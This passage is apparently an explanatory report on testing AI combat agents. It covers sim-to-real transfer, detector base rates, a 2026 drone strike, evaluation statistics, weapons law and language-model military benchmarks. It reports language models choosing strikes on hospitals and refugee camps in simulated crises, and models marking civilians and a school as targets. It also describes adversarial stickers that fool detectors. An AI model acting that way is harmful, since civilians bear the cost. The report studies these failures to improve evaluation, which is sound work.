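| Move a cup of water | adjusting a policy learned from demonstrations | 20% | 100% |
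| Put a cereal box on a shelf | steering a policy learned from demonstrations | 13% | 33% |

In the cereal task, fragile objects stood on the same shelf. The training method could steer the existing policy but not change it. That policy came from people who had not been warned about damage, so it may have contained few safe movements to choose from. The shelf task may also be harder. The three results can't distinguish between these explanations because both the task and the training method changed each time. A harm penalty added late in a combat agent's training could have the same weakness, which is worth testing for.

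Safe completion also shows how often an agent succeeds without doing harm, which can't be calculated from HASARD's two averages. But it doesn't show how bad the other episodes were, so a trainer needs both kinds of figure.

Measuring only whether an agent finishes a task can hide how rarely it finishes safely. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from NVIDIA, without training it further. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but in only 4% without damage. It turned on a stove in 88% of attempts, but safely in only 8%.

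The damage penalty depends on settings that someone has to enter by hand, such as how much force an egg can take or how much water a laptop can withstand. If the force limit for the egg is too high, the robot can learn to squeeze too hard and still receive a perfect safety score. Objects on a shelf are also much easier to protect than people, because they don't move on their own.

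## From simulation to real operations

Balaji and colleagues' robots learned to protect plates and cups that existed only in software, and the bystanders in the Doom tasks were also simulated. A policy usually performs somewhat worse when it moves from simulation to a real machine among real people, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap. A combat agent in a city has to retain three abilities after that move: control (steering the vehicle), recognition (using sensor data to tell people and objects apart), and restraint (choosing actions that spare civilians, given what it has recognised).

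An agent can keep one of these abilities and lose another. It might drive smoothly down a real street but mistake a family for fighters. Or it might recognise the family but attack the house next door, because walls in its simulator protected everyone behind them. Passing a steering test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will recognise civilians or hold back when an attack would endanger them.

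### Learned control in real vehicles

In December 2022, DARPA began flying AI software in the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter that engineers can program to handle like other planes. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four development teams flew their software against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, with a safety pilot on board. The programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", and did not say what they were.

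In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, according to an officer at the Air Force's test pilot school quoted in DefenseScoop (2024). AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots never had to take over.

These flights are good evidence that software can fly a fighter near another aircraft, but the dogfight results are not public. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) gives no results, and The Washington Times (2024) reports that neither DARPA nor the Air Force's research laboratory said who won. The well-known 5–0 victory over a human pilot took place in a simulator in 2020, before the AI had learned the rules that keep pilots safe. The X-62A team also made more than 100,000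 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, so the later flights tested different software. Neither DARPA account mentions reinforcement learning, so the X-62A is only indirect evidence for that method. Centaur, which Helsing trained with reinforcement learning, flew in the Gripen E in 2025.

Norwegian defence researchers tested reinforcement learning in 2024 on the Milrem Themis, an unmanned tracked ground vehicle, and reported the test in *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*. The learned policy's task was to keep the vehicle moving along a set route during simulated cyberattacks, which switched components such as the brake or the generator to the wrong state. The policy could switch a component on or off, or do nothing, but it did not steer.

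The tests took two days, and the first was spent mostly on debugging. The policy got the Themis moving again after attacks, but attacks and responses followed each other so quickly that the vehicle lurched between accelerating and braking. It also stood idle between commands because the real tracks took time to respond. The researchers did not measure how often it completed its mission. Milrem had configured seven of these vehicles to evacuate casualties in Ukraine, where wounded passengers would feel this stopping and starting.

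*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes in more detail a trial of learned control on a harder task, flying a small winged drone to chase other drones. The policy was trained with PPO entirely in simulation. In flight, it used camera data to control the throttle and control surfaces directly, without an autopilot.

The researchers worked up to the real task in three steps. They began with a stationary virtual target, which existed only as a computer-generated signal in the camera data, then made it move, and finally sent up a real drone whose pilot tried to dodge.

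| Target | Attempts | Interceptions | What counted as an interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | flying through the target on video |
| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 | coming within 3 metres |
| Real drone | 6 | 3 | coming so close that the pilots took over to avoid a collision |

The standard for the real drone was looser. From the video, van Hamersveld and colleagues estimate that the three successful chases came within 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, and they believe the true distances were smaller in the last two. Against the moving virtual target, passes at 5.6 and 7.3 metres had counted as misses. It is uncertain whether any of the three real chases would have met the 3-metre rule, and nobody can check because the target's flight log failed 17 seconds after launch. With only six attempts, three successes are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about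 12% and 88%.

Several of the problems in flight came from how the policy was trained and run, not from aerodynamics. In early flights it received sensor readings 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained on 40 to 50. An earlier version also took the time since the start of the chase as an input. The controller kept running while a human flew the plane, so this number soon exceeded anything in training, and the policy became unpredictable. Because every training episode ended at the moment of interception, the policy had not been trained on what came next. After passing through the virtual target, it turned sharply to look for it again. A combat agent whose training episodes end when it captures a crossroads would be equally unprepared for the minute afterwards, when residents may come out of their houses.

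Yet a bug that made turning about twice as hard in the simulator as in reality caused little trouble, and the researchers found it only after the flights. A team can't easily predict which of its simulator's errors will matter.

In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) also moved a policy from simulation to a real drone without further training. The drone flew indoors for 28 seconds without crashing and caught a simulated target seven times. Motion-capture cameras gave the policy the drone's exact position and the simulation supplied the target's, so the trial tested only control.

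None of these trials included civilians or reported any measure of harm to them. The winged interceptor's reward covered closing in, keeping the target in view and flying stably, but nothing on the ground below. Over a city, even a perfect interception could injure people when the drone falls. Gavin and colleagues sensibly chose a net, partly to avoid uncontrolled crashes and debris, but their reward has no term for people below either.

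### The same detector in a crowded street

A detector can become less reliable in a new place even if its error rates stay the same, because fighters may be a smaller share of the people there. Suppose a detector finds 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 2% of civilians. In training scenes with 500 of each, it flags 475 fighters and 10 civilians, so about 2% of the people it flags are civilians. In a street with 10 fighters and 990 civilians, it flags an average of 9.5 fighters and 19.8 civilians, so about 68% of the people it flags are civilians.

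Only the mix of people has changed. The effect follows from a short formula:

odds that a flagged person is a fighter = (fighters ÷ civilians) × (0.95 ÷ 0.02)

The second bracket describes the detector and equals 47.5. In the training scenes the first bracket is 1, so the odds are 47.5 to 1. In the street the first bracket is 10 ÷ 990, so the odds drop to about 0.5 to 1. To make a flag as reliable in the street as it was in training, the developers would have to cut the share of civilians the detector wrongly flags from 2% to about 0.02%.

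A policy trained on the balanced scenes has learned that a flag nearly always means a fighter, and it will act on that in the street. An action filter can make the same mistake if its designer requires 95% certainty but calculates that certainty from the training scenes. The filter will then allow attacks on every flagged person in the street, including the civilians among them.

The designer could correct for this by putting the true proportion of fighters into the formula, but in a war nobody knows it. If 50 of the same thousand people were fighters, about 29% of those flagged would be civilians; if only two were, about 91% would be. An intelligence report that a district is "full of fighters" would therefore make the agent treat its detector's flags as far more reliable, whether or not the report was true.

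A second look at the same person may repeat the first error, so it helps less than an independent check would. If half of the 2% error rate comes from civilians who look like fighters every time, requiring two flags would still leave about ten civilians and nine fighters flagged.

This assumes that the 95% and the 2% hold outside the training data. Van Hamersveld and colleagues found their detector less robust in the air than expected, especially when it viewed a thin target from behind against a cluttered background. During the first chase of the real drone, the detector locked on to a bird or another aircraft. The operators also mistook the object for the drone and switched the policy on. The interceptor flew normally as it chased the wrong object, and after 3.7 seconds without a detection it was still steering by the object's estimated position.

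The researchers had trained the policy to cope with gaps in detection but had not simulated false detections. The persistence that helped it pursue real targets also prolonged its pursuit of false ones. The researchers list birds, clouds and high-altitude civilian aircraft among the wrong targets that such a system might pick up.

An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), DARPA's Matt Turek explains that a specially designed sticker can make a model mistake a tank for a school bus. DARPA has funded defences against such tricks. But developers may respond by setting the detector to flag more apparent buses as possible tanks, which would endanger civilians. This would catch more disguised tanks, but it would also flag a larger share of real buses, and a city has many more buses than tanks.

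### No field measure of restraint

No known public study measures how much civilian harm a simulation-trained policy causes in field trials or operations. There are no known published harm figures from two relevant DARPA programmes, OFFSET, which worked on swarms of small robots for urban combat, and URSA, which worked on distinguishing hostile people from bystanders. Armed forces may have unpublished results, but outsiders can't count them as evidence.

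Good control and recognition would not close this gap. In the earlier example of the house with fighters in it, waiting causes 0.05 expected casualties because most residents leave in the meantime. Suppose that in the real district most residents stay in their cellars, so waiting causes 0.25. The agent steers perfectly, correctly identifies everyone it sees, and waits as it learned to. Its behavior would look restrained to an observer, but it causes five times the harm that the simulator predicted and exceeds the limit of 0.1 casualties per mission. It would have had to hold fire to stay within the limit, but waiting had always been enough in training.

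Gavin and colleagues' simulations show that a policy's success can depend heavily on how others behave, even when the physics stays the same. In a 40-metre arena, their trained pursuer caught 66.5% of targets that had learned to flee, while a simple rule that flew straight at the target caught 24.6%. When the target hovered, the simple rule caught it every time and the trained pursuer only 20.7% of the time. They suggest that the pursuer had probably never encountered a hovering target in training, because its opponent always tried to escape. In a smaller arena, where training probably included more targets that hardly moved, the trained pursuer caught 90.7% of the hovering ones. If simulated civilians always run from gunfire, a combat agent could be just as unprepared for people who freeze.

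Some forms of restraint can't transfer because the simulator can't represent them. Corbett notes that the simulator behind AGAMOTTO does not reproduce reconnaissance, such as sending a few soldiers ahead to confirm where the enemy is. Soldiers often need this kind of check to meet their legal duty to verify a target. An agent trained without reconnaissance can't learn when to recommend it, so the squad leader would have to add it to the plan.

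Restraint is also harder to measure than control. A pilot can see from a video whether an interceptor reached its target. Testers cannot let anyone be harmed in a field trial, so they have to count near misses, such as the times the agent would have fired with a role-player in danger. In operations the harm is real, but investigators may be unable to reach the site, and armed forces do not always send them. Even with an accurate count, evaluators would have to compare the agent's decisions with what a human commander would have done in the same street.

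### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) summarises the fullest investigation, which is by the New York Times. Operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, where an experimental AI system was supposed to choose the exact target. The system had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby.

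Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of the same investigation, adds that the drone hit a wall and that one of the dead was a 19-year-old student who had tried to run. It also quotes Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

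The evidence for self-targeting comes mainly from wreckage. Drones from this and other attacks on the city carried a small Nvidia computer and had no antenna. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia but buyers can get it through resale markets. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones by radio, and the computer is powerful enough to recognise objects in images. Neither shows which object the software picked, and the experts describe the propane tanks only as the most likely target. Other outlets rely on the New York Times, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

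People chose the petrol station as the target for the drone that Ruberry's headline calls "fully autonomous". They had to judge before launch whether the station was a military objective, and the drone, however capable it was, could not correct a wrong judgment afterwards.

The immediate problem seems to have been poor control, since the drone did not get past the building. But better control might not have saved anyone, because if the drone had reached a propane tank, as its operators apparently intended, the explosion could have killed more people. By the usual measures of progress, such as how often a drone hits the chosen object, that outcome would count as a success.

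The strike shows what a self-targeting weapon can do in a city, but it isn't evidence of how well reinforcement learning transfers from simulation, because no source found so far reports that the drone's developers used that method. The accounts describe a system that learned to recognise objects, and engineers usually train such systems on labelled images. There is also no sign that anyone tried to teach the drone to spare bystanders, so its failure to spare them isn't evidence of whether such training works.

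### Varied scenarios, real data and staged trials

The main ways for developers to narrow the sim-to-real gap are to vary the simulation, use data from real sensors, and move to real operations in small steps.

Varying the simulation works well for physical quantities. Van Hamersveld and colleagues built only a rough model of their aircraft, then randomly changed its properties by up to 30% during training, so the policy learned to fly many slightly different aircraft. The real aircraft was similar enough to these for the policy to work on it. But the method prepares a policy only for the range of conditions it trained on. The simulated targets in training flew at up to 12 metres per second in each direction. When the researchers later simulated targets at 20 metres per second, the trained policy intercepted 70% of them, while a simple pursuit rule intercepted 92%.

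A designer can't measure a normal resident of a besieged city and vary the result by 30%, as an engineer can with a wing, so the simulation has to vary the kinds of civilian behaviour as well as the amounts. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) describes a method that might help. Half of the training episodes used the newest opponent, and the rest used a library of earlier opponents, favouring those the policy handled worst. In simulation, this produced policies that coped better with different strategies. A library of civilian behaviours could similarly stop a combat agent from forgetting what it learned about families who shelter at home while it practises on crowds that flee.

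Real sensor data are most useful for recognition. Van Hamersveld and colleagues did not know their detector's true error rates, so they trained the policy with as much noise as possible. This made the policy robust but probably more cautious than necessary, and the training still left out the birds. For a city, a developer could record streets with the vehicle's own cameras at dusk, in rain and through smoke, and have people label the recordings. The test set should contain as small a share of fighters as a real street, because a balanced one hides the base-rate problem. It may be hard to get many such recordings. Turek says data are a challenge for the US government, which has little compared with what companies collect from the internet.

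A recording also can't show how people would have reacted to a different action. If a family stays indoors while a vehicle passes the end of their street, the footage doesn't show what they would have done if it had stopped at their door. Recordings can therefore improve an agent's recognition but teach it little about restraint.

Staged trials limit the damage from errors that the other two methods miss. They can also show which ability is failing. Van Hamersveld and colleagues started with virtual targets so that they could check control before adding the uncertainties of a real detector. Once the policy had hit the stationary target, they stopped changing it, so that later flights tested the same policy. The X-62A team instead rewrote software between flights. That is a reasonable way to develop a system, but the early flights provide little evidence about the final version.

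A similar sequence for restraint could begin with the agent running in the background during exercises, controlling nothing and recording what it would have done. Next, it could drive an unarmed vehicle through a training village with role-players. In later stages, a commander would have to approve every action. At each stage, testers would compare the near misses with the simulator's forecast and return to the simulator if the two disagreed.

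Some projects don't allow time for this. Corbett wants AGAMOTTO to produce a plan for a specific mission and terrain within six hours, including the training. No one could run a field trial of a new policy in that time. The Army could test the training method in advance on many past missions, but it would be trusting each new policy based on how earlier ones performed.

### Why wartime behaviour is hard to sample

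A designer needs data from real wars to choose a realistic range of civilian behaviour. Researchers can't collect this data by experiment because they would have to put people in danger. Role-players in a training village are a poor substitute because they know that nobody will hurt them, and they aren't short of sleep or worried about a child in another part of the city.

The civilians researchers can observe are unrepresentative. Street cameras record only people who go outside, and phone data cover only those with a charged battery and a working network, so a family that has spent three days in a cellar appears in neither source. A simulator that relied on these data would put too few people in cellars, where the agent's sensors are also least likely to find them.

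Large datasets can contain surprisingly little information. Residents of one district hear the same explosions, use the same shelters and follow the same rumours, so their behaviour is similar. Statisticians estimate the number of independent observations that a clustered sample is worth as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of people, m is the number in each district, and ρ measures how alike people within a district are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 1,000 people in each of five districts and ρ at only 0.1, the 5,000 people are worth about 50 independent observations. Recording another thousand people in the same districts would barely help. The designer needs more districts and more wars, which are not available on request and which may differ in ways that matter.

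Civilian behaviour also changes in response to the weapons. After a few drone strikes, people may avoid petrol stations, stop queueing in the open or run at the sound of a propeller. If residents noticed that an agent turned back from busy streets, some might gather outside to protect their homes. Data collected before the agent arrived would then be out of date, because its presence had changed how people behave.

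A designer can prepare for some differences between simulation and real operations by having the agent compare residents' behaviour with that of simulated residents in training, and hand over to a commander when the two diverge. This check could detect a crowd walking towards the vehicle when simulated crowds walked away, but it would miss a family in a cellar, because the agent would see an empty street, as it had in training.

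## Testing a trained system before use

Before anyone uses a combat agent, an evaluator has to judge how often it would harm people its sensors miss, and how it would behave in situations nobody listed in advance. The evaluator might be a test engineer, a military lawyer or an adviser to a parliamentary committee, and probably did not build the agent. A developer's success rate and a few good replays are not enough to judge either one.

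### What to ask the developer for

| Ask for | Reason | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The training goal, with every weight and mission value | A weight on harm means nothing without the values it competes with | "We penalise civilian harm", with no numbers |
| The mix of scenarios in training and testing | Easy scenarios pull down the average harm | Most streets are empty |
| Harm counts kept apart from the reward | The score can rise while harm moves to where the reward doesn't count it | Only a reward curve |
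| Results from cities the agent never trained on | The agent may have memorised its training cities | The developer picked the test cities after seeing results |
| The worst episodes as well as the averages | Rare disasters disappear in an average | No replays of failures |
| The conditions under which use must stop | Every test leaves some cases out | Nobody has the authority to stop it |

If the developer adjusts the training after seeing the test results and then tests again in the same cities, the agent gradually becomes fitted to those cities. The evaluator should therefore keep some cities secret for a final test. If the agent causes 0.05 civilian casualties per mission in its training cities and 0.15 in the secret ones, much of its restraint depends on knowing the training cities.

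Randomly drawn scenarios show how often the agent causes harm, but they may never include the most dangerous combinations of conditions, such as darkness, smoke and a returning crowd. Testers also have to search for these combinations deliberately, changing one condition after another until the agent causes serious harm. The failures they find show the developer what to fix and the commander which conditions to avoid, but not how often the agent fails, because the scenarios were chosen to make it fail.

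The evaluator also needs to compare the agent with a baseline, such as officers or a simple set of rules facing the same scenarios. An agent that harms civilians in 2% of missions would be an improvement over officers only if they did so more often. The tested version must be the one that goes into use, since retraining can change any of these results.

### How many harmless runs are enough

Suppose a developer claims that an agent harms civilians in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent runs would be 0.999ⁿ. The evaluator wants enough runs to make such luck unlikely, with a probability of at most 5%:

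0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

An evaluator needs at least 2,995 runs, or about 3,000, without a single case of harm to claim with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below 1 in 1,000 runs. The rule of three approximates the upper limit on that rate as 3 ÷ n after n harmless runs.

If one run causes harm, the required number of runs rises to about 4,750, and if two do, it rises to about 6,300. The evaluator has to set the number of runs and permitted failures before testing, because a developer who can keep extending a failed test gets extra chances to pass by luck.

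Testing many versions makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 passes the 3,000-run test about 5% of the time. If a developer submits ten such agents, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The evaluator should therefore ask how many versions failed before the current one. A good agent can also fail, since one with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will still cause some harm in the test about a quarter of the time.

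Runs in the same city may have similar results, which makes 3,000 runs worth fewer than 3,000 independent ones. Suppose there are 100 runs in each of 30 cities, and ρ, the correlation between results within a city in the previous section's formula for clustered samples, is 0.1. The runs are then worth about 275 independent runs, which support a limit of only about 1 in 90. Adding cities helps more than adding runs in the same cities. If no run records any harm, the evaluator can't estimate ρ from the results and has to assume a value.

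The result also applies only to the simulator's mix of cases. If 2,700 of the runs take place in empty streets, the other 300 show only that the rate of harm in inhabited streets is below 1 in 100 runs. If no simulated building has a cellar, even a million harmless runs provide no evidence about whether the system would harm families in cellars.

Field trials could supply some of that evidence, but there would be far fewer of them than simulated trials. Van Hamersveld and colleagues, for example, flew six real chases with their interceptor. Six trials without harm would rule out only harm rates above about 39%, so field trials are mainly useful for checking the simulator's forecasts.

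Someone must also decide whether harming civilians once per 1,000 targets is rare enough. US officials claimed a pace of more than 2,000 targets in four days for their campaign in Iran. At that pace, an agent with this rate would harm civilians about twice every four days.

### When use must stop

A stopping condition has to be something that people can observe during an operation. Examples are loss of contact with the commander, an untested software change, a system that flags a much higher share of people as fighters than it did in testing, and residents who behave differently from the simulated ones.

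Actual harm is the most direct evidence, but it accumulates slowly. If the claimed rate of 1 harmful engagement in 1,000 is true, two or more in the first 500 would still happen about 9% of the time. Three or more would happen only about 1.4% of the time, so three would be strong evidence against the claim, but waiting for the third would mean using residents as test subjects. A better rule is to pause after the first case and resume only if investigators can explain it and show that the tests covered its cause.

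Stopping conditions work only if somebody checks for harm, so they should include a failure to investigate, for example if nobody has assessed the last ten engagements within a set time.

### ASIMOV and the difficulty of a scenario

A pass rate depends on how hard the test was. DARPA's ASIMOV programme tries to measure that difficulty. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts to develop benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of situations in which an autonomous weapon might operate, and for the readiness of a given system to perform in them. The programme does not build weapons or autonomous systems. Its larger aim, according to DARPA's *ASIMOV*, is a common language for the people who test military systems.

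The contractors are developing prototype software that generates scenarios and quickly produces variations of increasing difficulty. An easy scenario might be an armed vehicle alone on a road. A generator could then add a bus behind it, smoke that hides the passengers, and a report that the vehicle is evacuating wounded people. Testers could see at which step a system's decisions get worse.

Grading scenarios by difficulty would make pass rates easier to interpret. Suppose a system decides acceptably in 99% of easy scenarios and 60% of hard ones. It would score about 95% on a test with nine easy scenarios for every hard one, and about 80% on a test with equal numbers of each. A developer could therefore raise the score by adding easy scenarios, but an evaluator can prevent this by asking for the pass rate at each difficulty level.

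The seven contractors are CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales, and each explores a different approach. Their work covers several theoretical frameworks, how far ethics can be quantified, and safety and assurance, though DARPA's announcement doesn't match these subjects to contractors. The announcement dates from the start of the work, so it describes plans rather than results.

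The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". One obstacle is that experts disagree about some scenarios. If military lawyers split evenly over an attack, a system's score on it depends on whose answer the benchmark treats as correct. Leaving such cases out would remove the ones in which a commander most needs to know what the system will do.

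DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent a key facet of its ASIMOV programme. But if a commander wants a crossroads taken by noon, an agent that follows this intent closely may drive through a crowded market. A benchmark should score obedience and civilian harm separately, for the same reason that a trainer should keep reward and cost separate.

### Knowing the rule and following it

Other researchers have tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on military decisions. Nobody trained these general-purpose models to fight in a simulated city, but armed forces are considering them as advisers. The tests also show what different kinds of measurement can reveal.

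*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models know the rules. Its 519 multiple-choice questions, with three options each, draw on passages from the US law of war manual, training material on rules of engagement, and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. Three families of language models drafted the questions, and people checked that the source text supported each answer.

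The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4% across the twelve question categories. The weakest, Mistral 7B, averaged 81.1%, while guessing would give about 33%. Scores tended to be lower on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners. Johns and colleagues counted refusals as failures, because a model that declines to answer a lawful question leaves its user without help. Refusals were rare, and the highest rate for any model was 1.7%.

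One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm isn't excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. This is the right rule, but a model can give that answer without judging whether 15 deaths are excessive, as the commander must. Another question is about how quickly an ethics official must answer an enquiry about an officer's financial disclosure, so a model could gain points on it without being any safer as an adviser on attacks.

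Johns and colleagues describe strong results as evidence of competence on structured questions, but not of readiness for autonomous use. They also did not encourage the models to reason step by step, so the scores may understate what the models can do with more time.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied which actions language models choose in a simulated air crisis. In each 14-turn simulation, a single model controlled six fictional nations. Each turn, it chose three actions for each nation from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, split evenly across three regions.

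The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes per simulation on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. The dual-use target rate counts strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations. These strikes may be lawful, but they require an assessment of proportionality and precautions.

| Model | Civilian target rate | Simulations with at least one such strike | Dual-use target rate |
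|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

GPT-4o scored 95.4% on a test of the rules in one study but attacked civilian targets in about a third of the simulations in the other. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results are a good reason not to accept a knowledge test as evidence that a system will act with restraint.

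The civilian figures look less alarming per action than per simulation. The six nations together made up to 252 choices per simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1's civilian strikes were only about 1.4% of its actions, but that was enough to produce at least one in most simulations. The estimates are also rough, since with 30 simulations, a result of one in six is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 35%.

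Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target a fixed casualty estimate, based on the average of three historical cases. The average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a shorter test would have made all three models look more restrained. Because every nation in a simulation ran on the same model, it is unclear how much of the increase came from the models' own tendencies and how much from copies provoking one another.

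Averaging harm per strike can make a model look more careful when it does more damage. A single strike on a hospital, with an assigned value of 210, gives an average of 210. If the model also strikes twenty bridges valued at 5 each, the total rises to 310 but the average falls to about 15. Evaluators can avoid this problem by measuring total harm per simulation.

Drinkall acknowledges that the simulation may have encouraged violence, since half the available actions were strikes. The test also included no human comparison, so the results can rank the three models but can't show whether officers would have done better with the same list of actions. All three models now have successors, but newer models still raise concern. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, the independent evaluator Vals reported in November 2026 that advanced models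 regularly marked civilians and a school as military targets in simulated scenarios.

For an agent trained in a simulated city, Drinkall's approach is the more useful of the two. An evaluator could record every attack the agent chooses over long missions, count the attacks on civilians and on dual-use objects, and add up the expected harm. The evaluator would have to update each target's label as the facts change, because an airport that is civilian on the first day of a crisis may be full of military aircraft on the fifth.

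### Legal review of a weapon that learns

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the article does not require it to publish the result. US armed forces review new weapons under their own rules.

Whether a learned policy is lawful depends on the situations it will meet, because it may hold fire in one street and attack in the next. A lawyer can assume that a rifle will work in much the same way in every street, but can't judge a learned policy from a description of the hardware. The legal review therefore needs the engineers' test results, including the mix of scenarios behind them, and should approve the policy only for the conditions tested. A policy that passed in daylight with a commander in contact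 would need another review before it operated alone at night.

Retraining makes it difficult to decide when legal review should happen, especially for a system like AGAMOTTO that trains a new policy for each mission. Lawyers could not keep up if they had to review every new policy as a new weapon, but if they reviewed only the training method, they would never see the behaviour it produced. A workable compromise would be to review the method thoroughly and run a fixed set of automatic tests on each new policy, with a person reviewing any policy that fails.

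The US is moving towards faster reviews, at least for defences against drones. A September 2026 memorandum from Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons once reviewers have the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also forbids the military services to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Under that rule, a learning system could have another safety review after retraining only if the retraining counted as a material change that created new risk.

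### US policy on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it calls for realistic testing and for senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. The word "appropriate" allows for a system that selects its own targets, provided that people judged beforehand where and when to use it.

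Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense). Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks.

The 2023 text may not stay in force for long. In June 2026 President Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster while ensuring it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons (Formosa Deportiva, *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*). That deadline fell in early September, so an evaluator should check whether a newer version has replaced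 the 2023 text before relying on it.

The scope of the rules is also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. This matters for an agent that recommends attacks to an officer who approves nearly all of them, because its developer could call it decision support even though in practice it would be choosing the targets.

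Other Pentagon documents point towards more autonomy. Bloomberg reviewed the revised US doctrine on targeting, which officials approved in April 2026 without announcing it. According to Bloomberg's story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine envisages a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be accurate, since the relevant chapter of the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present.

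MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October 2026 letter in which Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which autonomous systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. Testing in realistic conditions is better than approval on paper. But if the Pentagon judges performance only by mission success, this selection works like a training reward with no penalty for civilian harm, and the Pentagon would keep buying agents that win by ignoring residents.

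### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Countries are still discussing whether to negotiate international rules specific to autonomous weapons. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. Its review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts a two-year mandate. The group is to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

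Many states wanted more than the UN talks produced. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Nearly 100 countries supported a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

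A state that wants to use a trained combat agent must currently follow the law of war and its own policies, but no treaty sets a testing standard for such systems. The ICRC wants binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Test results would matter a great deal for the first prohibition, because someone would have to show that the agent's behavior is predictable. The second would apply to any agent that directly targets people, regardless of its test results.

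### Could any test justify use?

The humanitarian argument for trained systems starts from the fact that soldiers in war get tired and frightened, fixate on a target and fire to protect themselves. Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argued that a robot could do better because it doesn't have to put its own survival first, so it could hold fire until a target was confirmed, even at the risk of being destroyed. Lewis and Ilachinski argue more narrowly for AI that helps people notice civilians they would otherwise miss.

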